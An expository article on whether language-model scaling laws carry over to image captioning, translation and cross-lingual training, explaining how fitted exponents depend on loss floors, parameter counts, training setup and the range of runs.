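# Whether language-model scaling laws carry over to multimodal and cross-lingual tasks

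## What a scaling law predicts and what carrying over would mean

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from the model's size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, measuring the loss of each and fitting a curve to the results. They can then use the curve to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. The best-known scaling laws describe language models that learn from text, mostly in English. It is much less clear whether the same laws hold for models that describe pictures, translate, or learn another language after English, partly because "the same law" can mean several things.

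### Loss, size, data and compute

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on that token is −ln p. The cross-entropy loss, written L, is the average of these losses over a large body of text, so lower is better. A model would need to give the correct token a probability of 1 every time to reach a loss of zero. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven would have a loss of 1.94.

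Scaling laws relate a model's loss, L, to three quantities. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Dataset size, D, is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, C is about 6ND, because training takes two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

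The most useful form of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the losses of more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss floor, the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. Text is not fully predictable even in principle, and E estimates the uncertainty that would remain. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of data. The constants A and B set how large these two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast each one shrinks as N or D grows. The measured loss minus E is the reducible loss, the part that a developer can lower with more scale.

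For their text data, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the parameters multiplies the size penalty by 2^−0.34, about 0.79, which lowers the total by less than 0.02. The next doubling lowers it by even less.

### The two laws for text

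The laws that made the subject famous came two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from a group based mainly at OpenAI. The group trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, as long as the other quantities were not limiting it. The exponents were 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for dataset size and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. They are much smaller than Hoffmann's 0.34 and 0.28, largely because they describe the whole loss, while Hoffmann's describe only the penalty above the floor E. Under Kaplan's law, doubling the model size multiplies the whole loss by 0.95.

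Developers wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Since C is about 6ND, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The split that gives the lowest predicted loss is called the compute-optimal allocation. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it strongly favours size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model more than five times as large and train it on not quite twice the data. Developers moved in this direction, and by early 2022 the largest dense language model had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, but had trained on slightly fewer tokens.

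Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so that with ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times as large. Three ways of estimating the exponent on N gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan's group partly to the learning rate, the step size of training, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all models and took some losses partway through it, before the rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to the shorter run. Most of Kaplan's models were also far smaller, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

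Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, was a test of the prediction. It used about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on nearly every evaluation. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

The allocation follows from the exponents. At the best split, moving a little compute from data to parameters lowers one penalty as much as it raises the other, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since C ≈ 6ND, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The quantity with the smaller exponent therefore gets the larger share of any new compute, because its penalty shrinks more slowly. This can seem backwards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points to the apparent contradiction in Kaplan's results,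 where data has the larger exponent but the advice is to grow the model.

### Captions, translations and new languages

An image captioning model writes a sentence that describes a picture. It is multimodal, meaning that it handles more than one kind of data. Captioning and translation models often have an encoder, which turns the input (a picture or a source sentence) into a series of numerical vectors, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to produce the output one token at a time. The text laws come mainly from models that have only a decoder, where N has one clear meaning. In a model with both parts, a developer can enlarge either one, and an extra billion parameters may not help equally in each.

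Continued pre-training is further large-scale training of an already trained model on new data, such as text in another language or images with captions. It often builds on cross-lingual transfer, the benefit that training in one language brings to performance in another. For example, a model trained on English has already learned things that help with Spanish. The loss depends on this earlier learning as well as on N and D, but neither variable accounts for it if D counts only the new tokens.

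### Four things that could carry over

The claim that the text laws hold for captioning may mean only that the curve has the same shape, with loss falling as a power law in model size and data towards some floor. Within text, that shape looks robust. Kaplan and colleagues tested models trained on web pages on books and Wikipedia, and the loss on those texts fell in parallel with the loss on web pages, at a nearly constant offset. They thought it natural to conjecture that the relations would extend to other generative tasks, such as images and audio, but wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of natural language and which were universal.

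The claim that the exponents are also the same is much stronger than the claim that the curve has the same shape. The constants can hardly be the same, because changing the vocabulary or tokenization rescales the loss, as Kaplan and colleagues note. A forecast can easily get the shape right and the exponent wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch on mixtures of captioned images, documents containing images, and plain text. For their main type of model, the exponent relating loss to compute was 0.042 on text and 0.061 on captions.

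Suppose a small captioning model has a loss of 4.0 (an invented figure), and a forecaster wants to predict its loss with a thousand times the compute. The text exponent gives 4.0 × 1000^−0.042, or 2.99, while the caption exponent gives 2.62. Both forecasts are power laws, which plot as straight lines on logarithmic axes, so a forecaster who used the text exponent would be right about the shape. But on the caption exponent, the model would reach 2.99 with only about 116 times the compute, so the forecaster would have overestimated the compute needed for that loss by a factor of more than eight.

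When Shukor and colleagues fitted the full formula, which includes a floor, α and β were almost identical for text (0.308 and 0.338) and captions (0.311 and 0.339). The floors differed clearly, at 2.22 for text and 1.57 for captions. A high floor flattens any curve fitted without one, so much of the gap between 0.042 and 0.061 may come from the floors rather than from captions scaling better. Whether an exponent appears to carry over can therefore depend on the formula used to fit it.

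The compute-optimal allocation depends on the ratio of α to β, not on their size. Halving both exponents would make every improvement take far more compute, but it would not change how fast the best N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and found that the best N grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53 respectively. They expected a similar trade-off between size and data in other modalities. Shukor and colleagues found an exponent of 0.53 for their main type of multimodal model, which fits that expectation, but 0.36 for a sparse version, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Both types were trained on data that included images, so the network's design can evidently change the allocation a lot.

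In the fourth sense, a law carries over if lower loss still brings better results on the task. Users of a captioning system care whether its captions are accurate and in the right language, not about its cross-entropy. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth gains in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and called for research into whether lower loss improves performance on language tasks. For Chinchilla it mostly did. The model averaged 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, though it did worse than Gopher in four of them. The link looks less consistent in captioning. In *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning*, Spravil, Houben and Behnke (2026) found that captioning loss closely tracked scores on one German captioning benchmark but hardly tracked those on another. So a law could carry over in the other three senses and still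 be a poor guide to the quality users will get.

### Why forecasters borrow the English law

Hoffmann's formula appeals to forecasters because it predicts the loss for any N and D, including choices that are not compute-optimal. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes this point in *Chinchilla Scaling*, which also disputes the formula's fitted values. Epoch had relied on those values itself. Forecasters often have no comparable formula for a captioning system or a model for a less-studied language. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) surveyed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and found that language generation was the most common task. They caution that scaling laws do not always generalise across architectures and training strategies.

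Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, describe scaling-law research as overwhelmingly focused on English, even for text, and ran 774 multilingual training experiments to broaden it. For models that combine vision and language, *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports that laws based on compute fail to generalise from one model family to another, and offers a method based on text benchmark scores instead. Few forecasters can pay for hundreds of training runs to fit their own law, so they use the English one and hope it holds. If it doesn't, they may advise a developer to build a larger model when more captions would have helped more, or the reverse.

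When Spravil and colleagues trained models on captions, they found no evidence that model size mattered more than the number of training samples. By their account, a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues had found that size mattered more when a language model learns a new language. Spravil and colleagues suggest from this contrast that known scaling behaviour may differ for multimodal tasks. Such a difference in the relative weight of size and data would affect the exponents and the allocation, but not the shape of the curve, since a power law fitted their captioning losses closely.

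## How to compare exponents from different studies

Two studies can report different exponents for the same behaviour because an exponent depends on the formula and training runs used to estimate it. Before comparing a captioning exponent with a text exponent, a reader should check whether each formula includes a loss floor, whether each exponent describes scaling with model size, data or compute, which parameters the researchers counted, and how they fitted the curve. The reader should also check whether training began from scratch and what range the runs covered. Even for text alone, including or omitting the loss floor can change an exponent by a factor of three.

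### The loss floor

Suppose that loss depends on compute as L = E + aC^(−c). The exponent c describes the reducible loss, L − E. A researcher who plots the whole loss on logarithmic axes sees a different slope:

d ln L / d ln C = (C/L) × dL/dC = −c × aC^(−c) / L = −c(L − E)/L

Because the reducible loss L − E equals aC^(−c), the slope of loss against compute on a log-log plot has magnitude c(L − E)/L. This equals c only if the floor E is zero, and it shrinks as the loss approaches the floor.

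A reported compute exponent depends on whether the irreducible loss, E, is subtracted first. In Hoffmann's law for text, α = 0.339, β = 0.285 and E = 1.69. When a developer splits compute optimally, model size N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the size penalty A/N^α falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty falls at the same rate, so the reducible loss has a compute exponent of αβ/(α+β), or about 0.155. At a total loss of 2.5, only 32% of the loss is reducible, so the slope of total loss against compute on log-log axes is 0.155 × 0.32, or about 0.05. That slope is 0.09 at a loss of 4.0 and 0.024 at 2.0. Two researchers could therefore correctly report exponents of 0.15 and 0.05 for the same law if only the first subtracted E.

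Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, compared the exponents of the two best-known text laws, Hoffmann's 0.155 and Kaplan's 0.057 (0.050 after a correction for batch size). They used Hoffmann's law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters and compute as Kaplan's group had, and fitted a curve without a floor (a minimum loss). This gave an exponent of 0.066, close to Kaplan's. They advise researchers to include a floor.

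A fitted floor is only an estimate, though, and it depends on the rest of the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, added one constant, k, to Hoffmann's formula so that the benefit of more data could depend on model size:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On Videau and colleagues' own grid of training runs, this lowered the average error on held-out runs within the grid from 0.81% to 0.33%. It also lowered the floor from 1.75 to 1.14 and raised α from 0.34 to 0.73. With unlimited data, the size penalty in the new fit would fall with an exponent of α times k (0.73 × 0.31), or about 0.23. The exponents 0.34, 0.73 and 0.23 all describe how the same models improve with size. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so they could not use the data to distinguish a constant floor from a penalty that shrinks very slowly.

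### Size, data or compute

The compute exponent is always smaller than α and β, and when α and β are equal, it is half their value. Comparing the compute exponent of a captioning law with the size exponent of a text law could therefore show a twofold difference even if the two laws have the same exponents.

Elasticity allows a fairer comparison. It is the percentage fall in loss for a one percent rise in model size or data, measured at a given model size and amount of data. Under Hoffmann's law, the elasticity for size is α(A/N^α)/L, and the elasticity for data is β(B/D^β)/L. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, these are 0.048 and 0.054. For the much larger Chinchilla, they are only 0.015 and 0.021, even though the exponents are the same, because its loss is much closer to the irreducible loss.

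Some studies multiply the effects of size and data instead of adding them, and leave out the floor. *Florenz* (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2025), the first version of a captioning study, uses L = kP^(−a)S^(−b), where P is the number of parameters and S the number of training steps. In this form the elasticities are a and b at every scale. The comparable figures for text are elasticities taken at a similar scale, such as 0.048 and 0.054, rather than Hoffmann's α and β.

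Under Hoffmann's law, the best model size grows as compute raised to the power β/(α+β), which is called the allocation exponent. The two elasticities are equal at the best split. A multiplied law has no such balance point. If compute is proportional to model size P times training steps S, then for a fixed budget the loss varies as P^(b−a). When a is larger than b, the law implies that a bigger model is always better, even if it trains for a single step. Developers can use such a law to see which input had more effect over the range the researchers tested, but not to decide how to divide a budget.

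### Which parameters count

Language models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in their vocabulary. Kaplan's group left embeddings out of the parameter count N, and Hoffmann's group included them. This hardly matters in large models. By Pearce and Song's approximation, embeddings make up less than 5% of all parameters in a model with a billion non-embedding parameters, but half in a model with 10 million. The ratio between the two counts changes with scale, so a relation that is a power law in one count is not a power law in the other.

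Pearce and Song tested how the method of counting parameters affects the allocation exponent, using five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The models, data and losses were the same in both cases, so the change in counting alone nearly reproduced the gap between Hoffmann's 0.50 and Kaplan's 0.73.

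Multilingual models are especially sensitive to this choice because they need large vocabularies. Spravil and colleagues built their smallest model from one with 0.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens. They gave its decoder a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which appears to be the main reason the new model had 0.4 billion parameters.

Captioning models also have an image encoder, and researchers often freeze part of the network, leaving those parameters unchanged during training. Spravil and colleagues froze the image encoder in all four of their models. In the two largest, they also froze the decoder layers, except for the new layers that connect the decoder to the encoder. Their P includes the frozen parameters, so their exponent for size reflects both the larger network and the smaller share of it that is trained. The usual estimate of compute, 6ND, assumes that training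 updates every parameter, so they instead used a formula that reduces the compute counted for learning according to the share of trainable parameters.

### Where training began

Hoffmann's models were trained from scratch, so D includes all their training data. In continued pre-training, D usually includes only the new data, which can make the data exponent look much smaller than it is.

If a model's earlier training is worth 10 billion tokens of the new data, training it on 10 billion new tokens instead of 1 billion raises the effective total only from 11 billion to 20 billion. If the data penalty falls with an exponent of 0.285 in the effective total, it shrinks by 16%. A researcher who counts only new tokens would attribute that 16% to a tenfold increase in data and report an exponent of about 0.07. A low data exponent after pre-training therefore does not prove that the task itself benefits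 little from data. This example is simplified, because earlier training may also help larger models more than smaller ones, which would change the size exponent too.

### What range the runs covered

A power law fitted without a floor gives a lower exponent when a study includes larger models, because the curve flattens as models grow. Even with a floor, the exponents can still depend on which runs are fitted. Videau and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to a full grid of model sizes and amounts of data, and then only to the runs that used less compute, along two edges of the grid where either the model was small or the training was short. Using only the edges raised the size exponent from 0.34 to 0.52, the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.36, and the floor from 1.75 to 2.16. The fit to the full grid explained 99.2% of the variation in held-out runs within the grid, but it was off by 5% on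 average for three much larger runs. The fit to the edges was off by almost 15% for those larger runs.

The ratio of data to parameters in the fitted runs also affects the result. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted three collections of text runs in different ways. The fitted law put the optimum below 18 tokens per parameter for large budgets when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. Most of the surveyed papers that reported the number of data points behind a law used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

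Range has an even stronger effect on standardised regression coefficients, which researchers sometimes use to rank the importance of size and data. Each coefficient is the exponent multiplied by the standard deviation of the logarithm of the input and divided by the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. It measures how much of the variation in a particular set of runs comes from each input, so it depends on which runs the researcher chose.

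In an invented law, L = kN^(−0.1)D^(−0.1), model size (N) and amount of data (D) matter equally. A researcher trains models of four sizes on four amounts of data, in every combination, with sizes and amounts evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If size and data each cover a factor of 10, both have a standardised coefficient of −0.71. If the researcher then widens the range of sizes to a factor of 1,000 and leaves the data as they were, the spread of log size triples. The coefficient for size becomes −0.95 and the one for data becomes −0.32, so size looks three times as important, although the law has not changed. Widening the range can even reverse the ranking. With exponents of −0.05 for size and −0.1 for data, the wider grid gives coefficients of −0.83 for size and −0.55 for data.

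The distortion would be small in the first version of Spravil and colleagues' paper. They trained four model sizes, from 0.4 to 11.2 billion parameters, for 500, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps each. Log size varies about 12% more than log steps, so if the two exponents were equal, the standardised coefficient for size would be about 12% larger. A study with a different grid of sizes and steps could have a much bigger imbalance, and its standardised coefficients would not be comparable with theirs.

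### How the models were trained and the curve fitted

Poorly chosen training settings can distort a scaling law if they hurt small models more than large ones. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by starting from a setup like Kaplan's, correcting one thing at a time, and estimating the allocation exponent after each change. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text.

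| Setup, with each correction added in turn | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Lower the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

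The starting values are close to 0.88, the exponent Kaplan's group first measured before adjusting it to 0.73 for batch size. The output layer turns the network's final vectors into token probabilities, and leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. During warm-up, the opening stretch of training, the learning rate rises. Kaplan's group used the same long warm-up for every model, so small models had to train longer than they should have to get past it.

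Hoffmann's group had blamed the learning-rate schedule for much of the disagreement over the exponent, but matching the schedule to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, it moved the exponent by the same amount in the opposite direction. This plausible explanation accounted for little of the gap, which is a good reason to be cautious about explanations of why captioning or translation exponents differ from those for text, unless somebody has tested them separately.

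Fitting can go wrong even when the training runs are the same. Epoch AI recovered 240 of Hoffmann's runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of a point, and fitted the same formula again. The size exponent barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.348, but the data exponent rose from 0.285 to 0.366, the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, and the constant B from 411 to 2,085. The new fit therefore reversed the original order, making the data exponent larger than the size exponent. The new order is not reliable either, because the two exponents differ by only 0.018 and each has a standard error of 0.02.

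Epoch AI traced the poor original fit to two mistakes. Hoffmann's group had rounded the data exponent to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, their optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why they reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent, which Epoch AI re-estimated at 0.51. Epoch AI calculated that a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

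The new constants lower the optimal ratio at Chinchilla's scale from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla at a ratio of 20, in line with their other two methods. The new constants also make Chinchilla's elasticities for size and data almost equal, at 0.014 each, as they should be for a model near the best split between the two.

Few papers give enough detail for readers to find mistakes in the fitting. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a formula to their results, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 shared their analysis code. When Li and colleagues fitted Epoch AI's reconstructed data and started the search from Hoffmann's published constants, they got almost the same constants, even though a wider search found a better fit. When they tried Kaplan's formula, the recommended training set kept coming out as one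 data point. They also warn against the common shortcut of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, because it exaggerates the effect of errors at small values. Spravil and colleagues fitted their 16 runs this way.

A better search for the best-fitting constants may still leave forecasts uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula in the usual way to four published sets of text runs. They then looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of this gap came from imperfect searches, since the usual method had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best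 still differed by a factor of 75.

Allocation advice seems to be more stable than these forecasts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Hoffmann's recommendation holds under various changes to the method, and both Porian and colleagues and Epoch AI found an allocation exponent near 0.5. The separate exponents are less reliable. If α has a standard error of 0.02 after 240 text runs, a captioning study that fits the same five constants to a few dozen runs will probably have a larger one. A difference of 0.03 between the two values of α would then be no evidence that captions scale differently.

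## Scaling laws for translation

A language model predicts the next word of a text using only the earlier words. A translation model also uses a complete sentence in another language, and its loss usually counts only the tokens of the translation. The German "Der Hund schläft" makes "The dog is sleeping" far easier to predict, but a translator could also write "The dog sleeps", so the loss should have a floor above zero. For translation, dataset size means the number of sentence pairs, which are much scarcer than plain text. Users care about translation quality, which researchers usually measure with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

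The main scaling laws for translation date from 2021 to 2023. They describe models trained only to translate, with at most 4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

### Why total model size is not enough

The translation models mostly had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) tested whether the total number of parameters predicts these models' loss, as it does for language models. They varied the encoder from 2 to 64 layers while keeping the decoder at 6, and then did the reverse. They trained on about 2.2 billion English–German sentence pairs, enough that a shortage of data would not limit the models.

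One of their models had 24 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, with 655 million parameters outside the embeddings. Another had 6 encoder layers and 20 decoder layers, with 630 million. A law based on total size must predict almost the same loss for both, but enlarging the decoder lowered the loss more than enlarging the encoder did. In the 2022 version of the paper, Ghorbani and colleagues report that the best power law in total parameters explained 96.8% of the variation in loss on one set of web text and only 78.8% on another. They replaced it with a law that has an exponent for each part:

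L(N_e, N_d) = E + A / (N_e^p_e × N_d^p_d)

Here N_e and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, p_e and p_d are their exponents, and E is the loss floor. This law explained 99.4% of the variation on both test sets. It also predicted the losses of models left out of the fit, including ten with randomly chosen numbers of layers and some larger than any in the fit. Ghorbani and colleagues plotted the exponents instead of listing them, so the values are hard to compare with those for text. On every test set, the decoder's exponent was larger than the encoder's.

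### When both parts grow together

Suppose that a developer always puts a share s of the N parameters in the encoder and the rest in the decoder. Then N_e = sN and N_d = (1 − s)N, and the law becomes

L = E + A / (s^p_e × (1 − s)^p_d × N^(p_e + p_d))

Since s is fixed, everything in the denominator except N is constant. The result is an ordinary power law in total size N. Its exponent is the sum of the two separate exponents, and the share s changes only the multiplier.

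The exponent in total size therefore depends on how the researcher enlarged the model. If the exponents were, for example, 0.2 for the encoder and 0.3 for the decoder, doubling both parts would cut the reducible loss by 29%, doubling only the decoder by 19%, and doubling only the encoder by 13%. Three researchers who enlarged the same kind of model in these three ways could report size exponents of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same task. If captioning followed this law, the size exponent that Spravil and colleagues report would mostly describe the decoder, because their models have a small encoder.

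The best share of parameters for the encoder is p_e/(p_e + p_d), or 40% in the invented example. An even split would raise the reducible loss by only 1%, while putting 90% of the parameters in the encoder would raise it by 46%. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise found in their fits that giving both parts the same number of layers, which puts about 55% of the parameters in the decoder, was almost as good as the best split, and that lopsided models were much worse. Many developers at the time preferred deep encoders and shallow decoders because such models translate faster.

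### The text used for testing

In Kaplan's experiments, switching to a different kind of test text shifted the loss by a nearly constant amount, but in translation it can change the exponent. Ghorbani and colleagues compared test sets in which translators had produced the target sentences from naturally written sources with sets made in the opposite direction. They estimated that their baseline model, which had six encoder and six decoder layers, would need to be 2.5 times larger to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 on every set with translated targets, and 11 times larger to do so on the sets with naturally written targets.

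They suspect that translated text is simpler and less varied than original writing, so a moderately sized model can already predict it about as well as any model could. Whatever the reason, English–German translation has no single size exponent, because the exponent depends on whether the German is original writing or a translation. Comparing translation with captioning would raise the same problem, since the style of the reference captions could also affect the exponent.

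Training on machine-generated text can stop translation models from improving with size. Ghorbani and colleagues trained models on German web text paired with English sentences that another model had produced. The test loss stopped improving at about 400 million parameters and then got worse. The model that produced the English had 380 million parameters. They suggest that the two sizes are related, but did not test this.

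### How much more sentence pairs help

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, varied data as well as size. They trained models with 393,000 to 56 million parameters on up to 51 million sentence pairs, and fitted a formula from Kaplan's work on text:

L(N, D) = [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/D]^α_D

N_C and D_C are constants. When data are plentiful, the second term vanishes and the loss falls as N^(−α_N). When the model is large enough, the first term vanishes and the loss falls as D^(−α_D). The formula has no irreducible-loss term, so its exponents are most naturally compared with Kaplan's for text.

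| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| German to English | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Chinese to English | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Web text (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.076 | 0.095 |

Gordon's size exponents for translation are about one and a half times Kaplan's for text, and the data exponents are about four times as large. For German to English, doubling the data lowers the loss by 22% when data are the bottleneck, while doubling the model lowers it by 9% when size is the bottleneck. But Gordon's models were much smaller than most of Kaplan's, and a curve fitted without a floor on the loss looks steeper at small scales. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that Gordon's models were too small to show a floor. The gap in the data exponents is probably too wide for this to explain fully, but nobody has checked by running both tasks over the same range.

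The exponents were stable within the range studied. Gordon and colleagues could estimate them from 3% to 6% of the data with an error of at most 0.026. They also reanalysed Japanese–English models from an earlier study co-written by Duh and found that varying the vocabulary size or the number of layers changed the constant N_C but barely affected the size exponent. With fewer than about 40,000 sentence pairs, the data law did not hold because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens was too large for so little text, but it held again when the vocabulary was reduced to 2,000.

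Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, went up to 512 million sentence pairs and asked which changes to the data or architecture alter the exponent. For a model of fixed size, they used

L(D) = α(1/D + C)^p

where D is in millions of sentence pairs. If D is small, 1/D is much larger than C and the loss falls as D^(−p). If D is large, the loss levels off at αC^p, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D. The change from one regime to the other comes at about D = 1/C, which was 18 million pairs for their main model. Beyond that point, most of the available improvement comes from enlarging the model.

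They then compared three architectures, filtered and unfiltered web data, and clean data with random errors added. They also tried back-translation, in which a model translates German text into English to create new English–German pairs. The last column below is the loss that their fitted constants imply for unlimited data.

| Training setup | Exponent p | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
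| Encoder-decoder transformer | 0.285 | 0.87 |
| Decoder-only transformer | 0.285 | 0.97 |
| Transformer encoder with an older type of decoder (LSTM) | 0.285 | 0.97 |
| Web data, unfiltered | 0.278 | 0.98 |
| Web data, filtered with Bicleaner | 0.278 | 0.99 |
| Clean data | 0.296 | 0.87 |
| Errors added to source sentences | 0.296 | 1.00 |
| Errors added to target sentences | 0.296 | 1.98 |
| Back-translated data | about 0.19 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

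When two setups share an exponent, a developer can make up for the worse one with a fixed multiple of the data, at least while data are scarce. By the fitted constants, matching the loss from filtered web data took about 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs. Errors in the target sentences did not change the exponent, but they more than doubled the loss at which the curve levels off, so more data could not make up for them. Only back-translation clearly lowered the exponent. Using a larger back-translation model improved the constants but did not change the exponent.

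The exponents within each group match exactly because Bansal and colleagues fitted one value to the whole group. When they fitted models of different shapes separately, the exponents differed slightly. They calculated that random variation of 2% in the loss would give the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02, and changing dropout, a training setting, moved it from 0.27 to 0.23. Architecture and noise may therefore have small effects on the exponent, but the drop of about 0.09 for back-translation is too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

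Bansal's data exponent for translation and Hoffmann's for text are both 0.285, but this doesn't mean that data help both tasks equally, because Hoffmann's exponent describes only the data penalty above the floor, whereas Bansal's describes the whole loss while data are scarce. With 16 million sentence pairs, or about 0.9 billion tokens, a 1% increase in data lowers the loss of Bansal's main model by 0.15%. Hoffmann's law gives 0.10% for a text model of similar size, about 300 million parameters, with as many tokens. With 512 million pairs, the figures are 0.01% for translation and 0.05% for text. Extra data therefore helped translation more than text with the smaller dataset, but much less with the larger one. The comparison is rough, since Bansal's models went through the smaller datasets many times and Hoffmann's law describes a single pass.

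Unlike the size exponents, the data exponents were similar whether the target sentences in the test set were original writing or translations. The reason is still unknown.

### Several languages in one model

A developer who trains one model on several language pairs must decide how often to show it each pair. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) tested whether this choice alters the exponent. They trained over 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, each on two language pairs, with weights for a pair ranging from 5% to 100% of the training examples. For each pair i and weight w, they fitted

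L_i(N, w) = β_(w,i) N^(−α_i) + E_i

Only the multiplier β depended on the weight. When the group let the exponent and floor vary too, their estimates stayed within two standard deviations of one another. Giving German less weight therefore made models of every size worse at German, but doubling a model's size still cut the reducible loss by the same percentage.

The effect of sharing a model between languages can therefore be measured in parameters. If a mixed model with N parameters has the same German loss as a German-only model with N_eff parameters, then β_w N^(−α) = β_1 N_eff^(−α), where β_1 is the multiplier for German alone. Solving for the ratio gives N_eff/N = (β_1/β_w)^(1/α), which is the same at every size. For models translating from English, the ratio was close to the weight. A model with 1 billion parameters that trained on German half the time was about as good at German as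 a German-only model with 500 million.

Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference between training German alongside French and training it alongside Chinese, though many researchers had expected French to be the better match. Models that translated both German and Chinese into English, however, did much better than the weights alone would suggest, presumably because what they learned about writing English from one language helped with the other. All these languages had at least 600 million training sentences, so the results don't show what happens to a language with little data, which should benefit most from help from other languages.

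### Language models fine-tuned to translate

Developers now often start from a general language model and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a smaller set of translations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied this with bilingual models of 1 billion to 16 billion parameters, on translation and summarisation. They fitted

L(X, D_f) = E + A / (X^α × D_f^β)

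where D_f is the amount of fine-tuning data and X is another quantity, such as model size or the amount of pre-training data. In Hoffmann's law, the penalties for size and data are added together, so a larger model cannot reduce the penalty for having too little data. In Zhang's law they are multiplied, and doubling the model cuts the whole reducible loss by the same percentage however few translations the developer has.

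Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gained more from a larger base model than from more pre-training data, the text a model learns from before it sees the translations. The finding does not establish whether model size matters more than the number of translation examples, although it is sometimes read as showing that size matters more than data for translation.

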